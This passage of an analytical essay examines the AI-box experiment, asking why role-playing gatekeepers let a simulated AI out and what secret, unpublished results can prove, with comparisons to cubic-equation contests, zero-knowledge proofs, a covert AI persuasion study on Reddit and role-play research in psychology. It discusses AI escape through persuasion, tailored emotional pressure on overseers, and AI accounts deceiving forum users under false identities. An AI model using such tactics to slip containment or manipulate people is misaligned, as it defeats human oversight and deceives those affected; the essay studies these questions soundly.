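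This argument requires no brilliance or immersion, and it works even on a gatekeeper who has dropped out of character. It would fail if the conversation became public, so both players have a reason to keep it secret. Arepo added that Yudkowsky's choice of opponents tended to select people sympathetic to the first premise.

Another poster in the thread, DanielLC, objected that Yudkowsky and every gatekeeper would have had to lie, and that Yudkowsky was strongly averse to lying. Arepo replied that nothing in Yudkowsky's public statements contradicts the appeal. The gatekeeper could truthfully say "I let the AI out" and leave everyone to assume the wrong reason. That would still mislead the public about what the game was meant to demonstrate.

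The rules are somewhat unclear on this point. Yudkowsky's protocol bars the AI party from offering "any real-world considerations", which seems to exclude the appeal. But the examples that follow are payments and hired thugs, and some LessWrong readers took the ban to cover only material rewards. Yudkowsky says he followed the AI party's rules in both 2002 games and did not violate the spirit of the experiment. If we believe him, this explanation is unlikely for those games.

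In the only release that outsiders can read, the decisive exchange is about the AI's captivity, and appeals to considerations outside the game play no part. Alexei's game also fits this explanation poorly. He had strong feelings about AI safety, and the money he would have owed for releasing the AI was to go to Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He refused to release it even though doing so could have publicised the danger and funded work on it.

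### Curiosity, small sums and the dispute over stakes

The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's third game said they had gone in intending not to care about the money, because they wanted to see his methods. They thought that beating them had made Yudkowsky overconfident and that he went on to lose for that reason. They also predicted that he couldn't win against anyone with money, status or some other real consequence at stake outside the game.

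The recorded games fit this reasonably well. The stakes are known for eleven of the sixteen games in the table. Five of the six games in which a release cost the gatekeeper $40 or less ended in release. Only one of the five in which it cost hundreds of dollars or more did, and the gatekeeper in that game had resolved not to care. If stakes made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the expected direction would occur about 7% of the time. The games differed in many other ways, and Tuxedage's last reported win could spoil the pattern if that gatekeeper paid the advertised $3,000 for a release.

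Boredom alone is a poor explanation. The RationalWiki entry suggests that an AI party might win by being so dull that the gatekeeper gives in just to end the session. But in all three releases with a recorded length, the gatekeeper had stayed past the agreed time. Datawitch, the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, wasn't indifferent either, and reports playing to win once the game had started.

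If money protects gatekeepers, the low-stakes games may have been unrealistic, since a real gatekeeper would have far more than $5,000 to worry about. One LessWrong commenter told the third gatekeeper that they had not taken the game seriously, because a person guarding a dangerous AI has enormous stakes inside the story. Another commenter replied that a bet pays the gatekeeper to refuse even when they believe release would be best for the imaginary world. A real gatekeeper with that belief would have no such reason to refuse. On this view, the most realistic game has no outside stakes, provided the gatekeeper can really imagine being there.

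A simple model helps to show what each side has right. Suppose the gatekeeper thinks that the AI is safe with probability p, and that release would do an amount of good G if it is safe and harm L if it isn't. In life, release makes sense when pG > (1 − p)L. In a game the consequences are imaginary, so the player gives them only a small weight w, and a release costs the player a real sum m. The player releases the AI when

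w[pG − (1 − p)L] > m.

When no money is at stake, m is zero, and the player decides as they would in life for any positive w. Now suppose a good ending to the story matters to the player as much as gaining $50, and a bad one as much as losing $50. A player who is 80% sure that the AI is safe then values release at 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $50 = $30. That outweighs a $10 handicap but not a $5,000 bet, so with the larger bet the player refuses, though a real keeper with the same beliefs would have opened the box.

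Large outside stakes can hide successful persuasion, but when the stakes are small, a passing whim can look like persuasion. A player who is only 45% sure values release at −$5 and ought to refuse. But if seeing what happens next is worth $20 to them, that outweighs the −$5 and the $10 handicap combined, and they let the AI out.

The third gatekeeper called the real situation two-edged, because a real gatekeeper would have strong reasons both to refuse and to accept. For example, an AI that could cure diseases would offer real cures. Neither kind of game reproduces this, since a bet adds a real penalty for release but no real reward. Another commenter suggested that actual fear may also change how people think, which the model leaves out.

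### Loyalty within a small community

The RationalWiki entry says Yudkowsky won against followers and lost to outsiders. If so, the gatekeepers who gave in may have wanted him to succeed, or picked up on cues about what he hoped they would do, which psychologists call demand characteristics. But the entry gives no evidence about how close Russell or McFadzean was to him, and both started out defending the position he was attacking.

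The pattern is weak elsewhere. Alexei, who belonged to the community, refused, and pinkgothic won without feeling part of it. In the series known only from hearsay, nearly all the gatekeepers reportedly came from outside the community and gave in.

Personal friendship is harder to dismiss as an explanation. pinkgothic felt an absurd relief when Tarwedge released the AI, because she no longer had to question Tarwedge's capacity for compassion. Tarwedge may never have thought about this, but someone who refuses a friend's desperate plea, even a fictional one, may fear looking cold. That fear would be a reason from outside the game to release the AI, and no handicap measures it. Friendship also means the AI party knows the gatekeeper better, so a gatekeeper's loss to a friend can't show whether social pressure or that knowledge mattered.

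### Collusion and fabrication

Gatekeepers might have only pretended to give in. A commenter on datawitch's account pointed out that, in every reported escape, the AI party could have talked or bribed the gatekeeper into claiming to have let the AI out.

Yudkowsky's two later losses are the main evidence that his 2002 wins weren't staged. If they had been, he would have known he had no method, and would have had little reason to spend hours trying to win thousands of dollars from people who meant to keep their money. The gatekeeper in his third game made this argument and added that the losses also show he had no persuasive superpower. The argument against staging doesn't depend on who makes it, though a gatekeeper who had colluded would make it too.

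The games Yudkowsky lost are evidence against collusion, but they aren't conclusive. By his description, the challengers offered to pay if he won, and he doesn't mention owing them anything if he lost. A bluffer might therefore have accepted at little financial risk, although he would have put a perfect record in danger. If someone without a method would accept such games 20% of the time, and someone who believed in his method 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio for collusion is 1/4, and a 20% prior probability of collusion falls to about 6%. These inputs are guesses, but the losses would still count against collusion unless a bluffer was about as likely to accept the games as someone who believed in his method.

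The evidence for the other releases varies. A third party has vouched for the SoundLogic log. Tarwedge and pinkgothic could have invented theirs, but an invented log would probably not include a missing section, a missed deadline and a winner who felt like a fraud for days afterwards. Nobody outside the game has vouched for the contents of datawitch's log.

### Which explanations survive

Collusion is unlikely as a general explanation, and friendship or better knowledge of the gatekeeper explains most of what loyalty would. For the releases with usable testimony, the most plausible explanation is that the AI party supplied the facts that made release seem right, the gatekeeper took the story seriously, and little outside the story gave them a reason to refuse. Emotional pressure tailored to the gatekeeper was probably a large factor in Tuxedage's games, as was curiosity in Yudkowsky's third.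 An appeal to reasons outside the story remains possible for the games whose transcripts nobody but the players has read, especially the two from 2002.

The most useful single piece of evidence would be the reason McFadzean gave when he released the AI, reported by someone both players trusted to read the log. The commenter who raised the possibility of pretence proposed such a reader, who would answer a few questions and keep the conversation private. If McFadzean's reason concerned the public's view of AI, the outside appeal would be the right explanation. A reason drawn from the facts of the story would suggest that the AI's argument persuaded him, and one drawn from his own life would suggest pressure fitted to him. If he wrote that his character would open the box but he himself never would, the explanation would be immersion.

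## What an unpublished result can establish

Outsiders may never learn why McFadzean released the AI, because the players agreed to keep their conversation secret. Outsiders have to judge the result from a short message McFadzean wrote.

### The case for secrecy

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private mainly because readers who knew what had happened to the gatekeeper could more easily convince themselves that it would never happen to them. He also wanted to spare both players embarrassment, whether over the AI party's trickery or the gatekeeper's stubbornness.

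His worry about readers is reasonable. A reader already knows the outcome, can stop at any time, and sees words that the AI party chose for somebody else. If those words exploited one gatekeeper's weakness, most readers could truthfully say they would have resisted them, but would still not know which words might work on them. Some readers did dismiss the log that pinkgothic and Tarwedge published in 2015, though it changed other people's minds.

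But "I would not have been convinced by that" is sometimes a good objection. If a gatekeeper gave in to a feeble argument because they never cared much about holding out, readers should discount the result. Keeping the transcript secret prevents readers from dismissing the result for good reasons as well as bad ones.

Later games have strengthened the argument from embarrassment. datawitch, who lost to Ra in 2024, said things in the game that they would not want on LessWrong, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A gatekeeper who expects publication also has a reputation to protect, which is a strong reason, unrelated to the story, to refuse to let the AI out. The rules try to exclude such outside stakes. A promise to publish would therefore change the game. This is a good reason to promise secrecy beforehand, but a weaker reason to keep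 every detail secret twenty years later, when both players could agree to release some of them.

### What outsiders lose

Outsiders can't check that the two players followed the rules, because only they could report a breach and both have promised to reveal nothing but the outcome.

Outsiders also don't learn how the AI party won, which determines what a release implies for a real box. If the AI party exploited personal knowledge of the gatekeeper, a project could choose gatekeepers about whom the AI knows nothing. If it won with facts it supplied itself, gatekeepers could refuse to rely on anything they can't verify elsewhere. If the gatekeeper gave in to publicise the danger of AI, the result has no bearing on how to design a box. The outcome alone is consistent with all three explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer one precaution to another.

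Secrecy also makes it harder to prepare future gatekeepers. The anonymous gatekeeper who held out against Tuxedage for five hours had prepared by guessing at methods from earlier write-ups, which suggests that even hints help. Studying logs seems more likely to help against the weaker systems that a box has some chance of holding. A system far beyond human ability would probably find other arguments, and a keeper who had studied a few logs might be overconfident against it.

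Nobody else can repeat Yudkowsky's method because he hasn't published it. Tuxedage and Ra had to find their own, so their wins repeat his outcome without testing his method. This hardly matters for showing that a gatekeeper can be persuaded to release the AI, since a win by any method shows that. But someone would have to try the same method on many gatekeepers to find out how reliable it is.

Secrecy also makes it easier to dismiss the results as fake. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes, with evident enjoyment, an outsider who suspected that the tests were faked. On his own page, he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide, based on their philosophy of science, whether an anecdote is better than nothing.

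### A worked example

An announced release is testimony, and its strength as evidence can be roughly estimated with probability theory. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 10% chance, or prior odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that a particular AI party can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper who has firmly resolved to refuse. Suppose also that gatekeepers would announce a release in 50% of games if the hypothesis is true, and in 10% if it is false. The 10% covers all the other explanations, such as a gatekeeper who was less determined than they claimed or who wanted to see what would happen next.

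The likelihood ratio is 50/10, or 5, so one announcement turns odds of 1 to 9 into 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. A second announcement multiplies the odds by 5 again, to 25 to 9, or 74%. This assumes that the two are independent, which here means that if the hypothesis is false, the first announcement doesn't make the second any more likely.

The two 2002 games probably don't meet this condition. Yudkowsky played the AI in both, on the same mailing list and under the same two rules, so an innocent explanation of Russell's message might well apply to McFadzean's too. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is false, the first announcement raises the chance of the second from 10% to 40%. The likelihood ratio for the second announcement is then only 50/40, or 1.25, and it raises the probability from 36% to 41% instead of 74%. A release won by someone unconnected to Yudkowsky or his circle would add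 more evidence than a third win by Yudkowsky.

A published log would let readers judge whether the gatekeeper really resisted and then changed their mind. Suppose 80% of logs would give the impression that they did if the hypothesis is true, and 20% if it is false. A log that gives this impression would multiply the likelihood ratio by 4, from 5 to 20, and one that doesn't would divide it by 4, to 1.25.

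| Evidence, with invented numbers | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One announced release | 5 | 36% |
| Two releases, independent | 25 | 74% |
| Two releases that may share an innocent explanation | 6.25 | 41% |
| One release with a convincing log | 20 | 69% |
| One release with an unconvincing log | 1.25 | 12% |

Reading the log could change the reader's estimate a lot in either direction. The two results average to the original 36% when weighted by how likely each kind of log is, so a reader who hasn't seen the log has no reason to assume it would favour one side.

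The players agreed to keep the log secret before they knew the outcome, so we would expect them to withhold it whatever it contains. Their refusal to publish is therefore mostly not a reason for suspicion, as it usually would be because people are quicker to hide evidence that embarrasses them.

The result also depends on the reader's initial probability. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 0.1% chance reaches only 0.5% after the first announcement, and can reasonably remain unimpressed by a report that brings someone who started higher to 36%.

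### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky's protocol suggests that the players announce the game beforehand and that the loser report the result. A gatekeeper who releases the AI signs the message digitally if they can. Each result therefore comes from the player with the least reason to invent it, unless the two are colluding. The signature prevents the AI party from forging a release, but it can't show why the gatekeeper released the AI.

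Publicly listing every game in advance prevents an AI party from reporting only the games that ended in release. Such selective reporting matters because outsiders can't tell whether a reported release was genuine, and every unreported game is another chance for a false one. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that an AI party plays ten unannounced games and the public hears only that at least one ended in release. That would happen about 65% of the time even if the hypothesis were false (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and almost always if it were true. The likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.5, and the probability of the hypothesis from 36% to 15%.

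Neither safeguard tests the gatekeeper's resolve. Hal Finney proposed a public interview with a published transcript, which could test it by screening out half-hearted gatekeepers. If the interview halved the share of innocent announcements to 5% and changed nothing else, the likelihood ratio would double to 10, and one release would bring the probability to 53%. But gatekeepers who have publicly explained why they will never give in lose face if they do, which brings back an outside stake. If that pressure also cut genuine releases from 50% to 30%, the ratio would be 6 and the probability 40%, only slightly higher than without the interview. The AI party could also read the transcript and prepare answers to every reason in it.

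A trusted reader of the kind proposed after datawitch's game could provide much of the benefit of a published log without the embarrassment. The third party who read the SoundLogic log nearly filled this role. Ideally, a sceptic would choose the reader. Even then, the log wouldn't show the reader whether the players also spoke by telephone.

### The secret rule for cubic equations

Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy also kept their methods secret, but they could prove they worked. Scipione dal Ferro, a lecturer in Bologna, found how to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q in 1505 or 1515 and did not publish it, according to Katscher's *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*. He had good reason for secrecy, because lecturers challenged each other to public contests and, as *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations* explains, their salaries and reappointment depended on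 the results.

In 1535 dal Ferro's pupil Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of arithmetic in Venice. MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* translates Tartaglia's account of the contest, in which each man left thirty sealed problems with a notary and had forty or fifty days to solve the other's. All of Fior's problems required the secret rule. Tartaglia says he discovered the rule for himself eight days before the date for collecting the problems, and then solved all thirty in two hours.

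A contest like this can convince people because an answer is easy to check even for someone who couldn't have found it. Anyone can confirm that x = 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20, since 8 + 12 = 20. Finding the answer takes a rule, which Tartaglia later put into verse. One looks for two numbers u and v whose difference is q and whose product is (p/3)³, and then x = ∛u − ∛v. In this example u − v = 20 and uv = 8, which gives

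x = ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2.

An answer written in roots reveals much about the method used to find it. A capable mathematician might notice that 10 is half of 20, and that 108 is 10² + 2³, where 2 is a third of 6. In 1539 the physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano asked Tartaglia for the rule. Tartaglia refused, so Cardano asked for the contest problems with their solutions. Tartaglia refused again, because a single solved case would reveal the rule.

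People at a distance still had to rely partly on testimony. One acquaintance, Zuanne da Coi, told Tartaglia that he found the two hours hard to believe, although others had confirmed them to him. Doubt about the rule itself didn't last. Tartaglia gave it to Cardano later in 1539 under a promise of secrecy, and Cardano published it in 1545, after which anyone could try it.

Outsiders can't check Yudkowsky's results the way Fior could check Tartaglia's solutions to cubic equations. Fior wanted Tartaglia to fail, chose the problems himself and could test every solution by substitution. In the AI-box experiment, the question is whether the gatekeeper had really meant to hold out, and the gatekeeper's announcement gives outsiders no way to test that.

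### Zero-knowledge proofs

Tartaglia had to choose between showing his solutions and protecting his rule. Cryptographers have since found a way to avoid that choice with zero-knowledge proofs, in which one person convinces another that they know a secret without revealing any of it. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* explains the idea with a story from *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson.

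A passage in a cave forks, and the two branches meet at a door that opens only to someone who knows the magic words. The prover walks down one branch while the verifier waits outside, unable to see which. The verifier then calls out the branch by which the prover must return. A prover who knows the words can always obey, going through the door if necessary, without the verifier ever hearing them. One who doesn't know the words succeeds only if they happened to pick the right branch, which they do half the time. The chance of bluffing through ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and through twenty about one in a million.

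The proof works because the verifier picks the branch at random after the prover has gone in. The set-up also fixes a bluffer's chance at one half in each round, and the rounds are independent, so the chances multiply. The AI-box game has none of these features. Nobody knows how often gatekeepers would announce a release for innocent reasons, and the 10% in the worked example is only a guess. Further games against the same AI party may not reduce the doubt, because the same innocent explanation could account for every release.

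The cave procedure convinces the verifier who calls out the branches, but a film of it needn't convince anyone else, because the two people could have agreed on the calls beforehand. Similarly, the gatekeeper knows first-hand whether their own mind changed. Outsiders can't rule out a prior agreement, and unlike viewers of the film, they can't see the exchange either.

Cryptographers can solve this problem for some claims by letting a computation choose the challenges. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They had designed circuits that would let a future quantum computer break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with roughly a tenth of the computing resources that the best earlier designs needed. They withheld the circuits so that attackers could not use them, but recognised that unsupported claims could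 look unscientific and could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

The researchers therefore published a zero-knowledge proof that they have a circuit of a stated size which correctly performs the step of the attack that needs the most computation on 9,000 random inputs. They committed to one circuit by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the circuit. A program then generated the test inputs from the circuit itself, which kept the researchers from picking easy ones. A circuit that failed on 1% of all inputs would pass 9,000 random tests with a probability of 0.99⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10⁴⁰, so someone who tried trillions of such circuits would almost certainly not find one that passed. The guarantee still depends on the proof software being sound and on some idealised assumptions about the hash function.

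No program can test in this way whether a person had made up their mind and then changed it. But players could post a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the log straight after the game, so that anyone who saw the log years later could check that nobody had edited it in the meantime. Posting the hash would be free and would reveal nothing about the conversation, though it wouldn't show whether the two players had staged it.

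### Boyle's witnesses

The natural philosopher Robert Boyle had a problem more like Yudkowsky's, since most of his readers could not see his experiments. His air pump was expensive and leaky, and few other people owned one. In *New Experiments Physico-Mechanicall* (1660), he named witnesses, including the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren. He also described his apparatus and procedure at great length, including failed trials. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer call the effect of such writing "virtual witnessing", because it let readers picture the experiment as if they had been in the room.

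Boyle's readers had to trust his witnesses, and they did so partly because the witnesses were gentlemen and professors, though that status did not guarantee reliable testimony. But several people had watched the same event, and the written details let doubters question the account or try the experiment themselves. In the AI-box game, the gatekeeper is usually the only witness and is also the subject of the experiment. Boyle printed his failures alongside his successes, whereas Yudkowsky disclosed his two losses in a separate essay years after the first games.

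In a version of the game closer to Boyle's practice, several observers, including at least one sceptic, would silently read the chat as it happened. They could question the gatekeeper immediately afterwards and publish a joint statement. But the gatekeeper would know they were there, so the game would lose some of the candour that secrecy protects.

### The Zurich study on Reddit

A recent study of AI persuasion shows how much outsiders can learn from a result its researchers decided not to publish. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers with links to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider their view award the commenter a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' extended abstract, describes a preregistered experiment with three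 kinds of AI comment. A generic version used only the post. A personalised version also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. The third version came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
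| AI trained on past winners | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators asked the university to block publication, but it replied that it had no power to do so and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the researchers apologised after a public outcry and took their preliminary findings offline. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers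 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, according to a university spokesperson, the researchers themselves had decided not to publish.

Retraction Watch had kept a copy of the abstract, and Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments using a language model, whose labels they partly checked by hand. They found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or an ethnic background, and that 65% appealed to personal experience. Nobody can analyse McFadzean's game this way. Even with the Reddit comments, though, outsiders can't recalculate the success rates, because the comments aren't labelled with the model or version that produced them.

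The rates need that kind of check because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that weren't later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the comments on those 478 posts received roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, that would be about 7% of all 1,061, still more than twice the human baseline. So the deletions alone probably don't explain the advantage over human commenters, though they could have distorted its size. Forum members also asked how the researchers knew that the posters were people and not other bots. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators complained that the researchers had moved towards personalisation without a further ethical review.

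We can be fairly confident that covert AI comments led some people to say they had changed their minds, because the comments and the deltas were public. The claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people depends on a short abstract, and outsiders can't examine the data behind it. The result also may not carry over to other settings. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, openly reported a preregistered experiment in which covert arguments from a chatbot shifted opinion on an economic policy by only about one percentage point. The people in the Zurich study had also asked strangers to change their minds, whereas a gatekeeper starts out determined not to be persuaded.

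## What role-played experiments have shown in psychology and forecasting

Both players in the AI-box game know that there is no AI and that nothing will escape if the gatekeeper gives in. Since the 1960s, psychologists have argued about whether people playing a role behave as they would in the real situation, and a few have run the same experiment both as role-play and for real. Forecasters have had volunteers act out real disputes and compared the outcomes with what happened.

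### Cues about the right answer

People who take part in an experiment usually try to work out its purpose. The psychiatrist Martin Orne thought that they treat this almost as a problem to solve, then behave in a way that supports the hypothesis they have guessed. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), he called all the cues that convey the hypothesis "demand characteristics". These include campus rumours, the wording of the invitation, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can see that the researcher expects a change.

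Orne's participants were very cooperative. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them. His team also gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. People continued for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they later explained that they had thought it was a test of endurance. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group.

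In a more formal test, Orne and Karl Scheibe left people alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed an alarming release form and had a red panic button, as in studies of sensory deprivation. A control group of ten had no button and were told they were controls. Neither group was deprived of anything, but 13 of 14 measures differed between them in the direction expected from sensory deprivation, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% threshold. The trappings of a deprivation study had apparently produced part of the effect on their own.

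Orne believed that such people respond to the cues largely without noticing, so he did not think they were faking. He suspected that cues work best when they convey the experiment's purpose without making it obvious. A participant who sees plainly what the researcher wants may lean the other way to be honest.

The cues in the AI-box game conflict. Under the rules, the gatekeeper is supposed to resist, but the game is famous because gatekeepers gave in, and a release makes a better story. To check for this kind of influence, Orne suggested describing the procedure to people who won't go through it and asking how they would behave. If their answers match what real participants do, the cues alone might explain the result. Some gatekeepers made a similar prediction about themselves before playing. Tarwedge put his chance of releasing the AI at 0% and then released it, so he probably wasn't acting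 on cues he had picked up beforehand, though he could have picked some up during the game.

### Acting instead of deceiving

Many social psychologists in the 1960s misled their participants, for instance by telling them that an actor was another volunteer. Herbert Kelman's *Human use of human subjects* (1967) questioned this practice and proposed role-play as a promising alternative, in which researchers would tell participants the truth and ask them to behave as if the situation were real. Kelman conceded, in a passage quoted in *Deception in Experiments*, that many significant problems probably could not be studied without deception.

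Jonathan Freedman objected in 1969 that role-play mostly yields people's guesses about behaviour, and that relying on it would mean returning to a time when "intuition and consensus took the place of data". Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University support his objection. Milgram told each volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock after every wrong answer, in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteer didn't know this. Psychiatrists who were told about the procedure expected about one person in a thousand to reach 450 volts. In the version that later researchers used as a baseline, 26 of 40 people did.

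Geller (1975), in *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience*, replied that Freedman had attacked only the weakest kind of role-play, in which people hear a description and say what they would do. The psychologist Don Mixon called this non-active role-play. Freedman acknowledged that he knew of no study using what Mixon called active role-play, in which informed participants go through the whole procedure with props.

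Early results were still mixed. Daniel Geller describes a 1970 study in which role-players reproduced the obvious finding that people conform more to someone who seems competent, but missed a subtler one about when this effect grows. In another study, from 1974, role-players reported the same anxiety as deceived participants but did not show the same bodily responses. Similarly, a gatekeeper in the AI-box game can sincerely say that the AI seems dangerous without feeling the fear a real keeper might feel.

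### Milgram's experiment as a play

Milgram's study suited the dispute well because hardly anyone had predicted its result. In 1970 O'Leary, Willis and Tomich told their role-players that nobody would receive a shock, and 70% went to 450 volts. When asked to rate the learner's pain as if it were real, they gave almost the same ratings as Milgram's participants, but their ratings fell to nearly zero when they no longer had to pretend.

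Mixon (1972) used much less scenery, showing his actors a paper diagram of the shock generator and reading the parts of the experimenter and the learner himself. Six of ten men went to the end, close to Milgram's 65%, but with only ten people the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. In other groups, all ten women who played opposite a female experimenter obeyed, as did four of ten graduate students who already knew Milgram's work.

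He then read people part of a description of the experiment and asked them how it would continue. By changing the description, he moved predicted obedience from 0% to 90%. Gibson (2019), in *The Obedience Experiments*, explains that obedience rose when the script gave people reason to think the learner was safe and fell when it suggested real danger. Mixon suggested that Milgram's volunteers may also have trusted that a university would not let anyone come to harm, and so behaved rather like people in a play.

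Orne and Charles Holland had made a similar criticism in 1968, arguing that participants could tell the shocks were fake because the experimenter stayed calm while the learner screamed. Milgram answered that most participants said afterwards that they had believed the shocks were real, and that some of those who claimed otherwise may have been protecting themselves from an unpleasant discovery. It is hard to tell from a later interview whether a participant knew at the time or only said so afterwards. The same problem arises when a gatekeeper releases the AI and then says that it was only a game.

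Geller's own experiment is the most careful comparison. Milgram supervised it and lent the original equipment. Geller recruited men through New York newspapers, and a "project director" told them that the shocks were fake. The director never acted, so the men always had one person they could believe. Two judges then watched videotapes and rated how involved each man seemed, based on his voice, his posture and how seriously he treated the procedure. The table shows the share who went to 450 volts.

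| Version | Milgram's deceived participants | All role-players | Most involved third | Least involved third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 65% | 52% | 50% | 70% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 22.5% | 33% | 22% | 56% |
| Learner takes part on condition that he can stop | 40% | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The most involved third came close to Milgram's figures in two of the three versions. Geller argues that they responded to the conflict with authority, whereas the least involved obeyed because they knew that obeying did no harm. Questionnaire answers support this. Of the least involved men who obeyed, 63% said they would not have acted at all the same way if they had thought the shocks were real, compared with 27% of the most involved.

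The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each third contains only nine or ten men, and in the first version the middle third obeyed least, at 30%. The judges also looked for signs of distress, which a man who is about to refuse is likely to show anyway, so the involvement ratings may partly measure reluctance. Geller found that men who later refused already had higher ratings in the first three minutes. The judges' knowledge of the outcome therefore can't fully explain the link between involvement and refusal, but the finding is consistent with the ratings partly measuring reluctance.

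Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, asked the more basic question of how Mixon knew that his six men were obeying him and not playing the part of an actor who obeys. A matching percentage can't show this, because two groups can reach the same total for different reasons. Likewise, a gatekeeper in the AI-box game might release the AI because it persuaded them or because they are playing a persuadable character.

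### The Stanford prison experiment

The best-known role-play in psychology is a warning about the influence of the person directing it. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a Stanford University basement. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, the guards were tormenting the prisoners by the second day, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study on the sixth. Textbooks long presented the study as proof that merely being given the role of guard will turn ordinary people cruel.

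Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi challenged this reading in 1975 with a version of Orne's check. They described the set-up to students who had not heard of the study. About four in five worked out what the researchers expected, and about nine in ten predicted that the guards would be oppressive. The participants who played guards in the study could also have worked out what was expected and acted on it.

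Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, drew on the study's archives and interviews with 15 participants. He found that the staff had given the guards precise instructions for treating the prisoners, so the guards had not needed to guess. He also found that nobody had told the guards they were subjects too, and that participants were almost never completely immersed. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019), in *Rethinking the nature of cruelty*, published the transcript of a meeting in which David Jaffe, the student playing the warden, pressed a reluctant guard. Jaffe told him that every guard was going to be "what we call a 'tough guard'", in a passage quoted in Prison Legal News' *Landmark Stanford Prison Experiment Criticized Sham*. One prisoner who had seemed to break down later said he had been acting, though he had earlier described a real loss of control.

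Zimbardo responded in 2018 that the pressure on guards was mild compared with what real wardens and officers apply. Zimbardo, Craig Haney and colleagues (2018) called both the Stanford study and a later prison study for the BBC valid in a joint statement. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who had run the BBC study, also signed it, a year before they published the critical transcript. Zimbardo and Haney replied to the 2019 papers in 2020 and still defended their study as evidence of the power of dehumanising environments. Le Texier answered them in *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020), but the journal rejected the piece, partly because it added too little to his original article.

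Zimbardo defended the study by pointing out that real guards also have superiors who urge them to be harsh. He was right about that, but it means the study is about what people do when their leaders encourage cruelty, so it can't show that the role alone would have made them cruel.

The AI party in the box game also pressures the gatekeeper, but the game is meant to test that pressure. Jaffe's pressure was a flaw because the researchers claimed that the guards had needed none. The corresponding flaw in the box game would be pressure from outside the conversation, such as a gatekeeper's sense that friends or fellow list members hope the AI will be released.

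### Acting out real disputes

The strongest evidence for role-play comes from forecasting. J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, and Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, took real conflicts with known outcomes and disguised them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover, a quarrel between two countries over water and an occupation of a museum by artists. Students read a short description, took the roles of the parties and negotiated with each other. The researchers treated the students' decision as a forecast of what the real parties had done.

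By 2001 Armstrong had results from five situations. Role-players matched the real decision in 56% of 143 forecasts, while people using unaided judgement were right in 16% of 172. Green (2002) then compared methods on six conflicts. Role-players were right 64% of the time, game theorists 37% and students using their own judgement 28%. Green and Armstrong later tested experts, as well as people who tried to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting it out.

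| Method | Conflicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 8 or 9 | 28% |
| Novices' unaided judgement | 8 | 29% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 8 | 32% |
| Novices thinking through each party's role | 9 | 33% |
| Experts thinking through each party's role | 9 | 31% |
| Novices acting out the conflict together | 9 | 60% |

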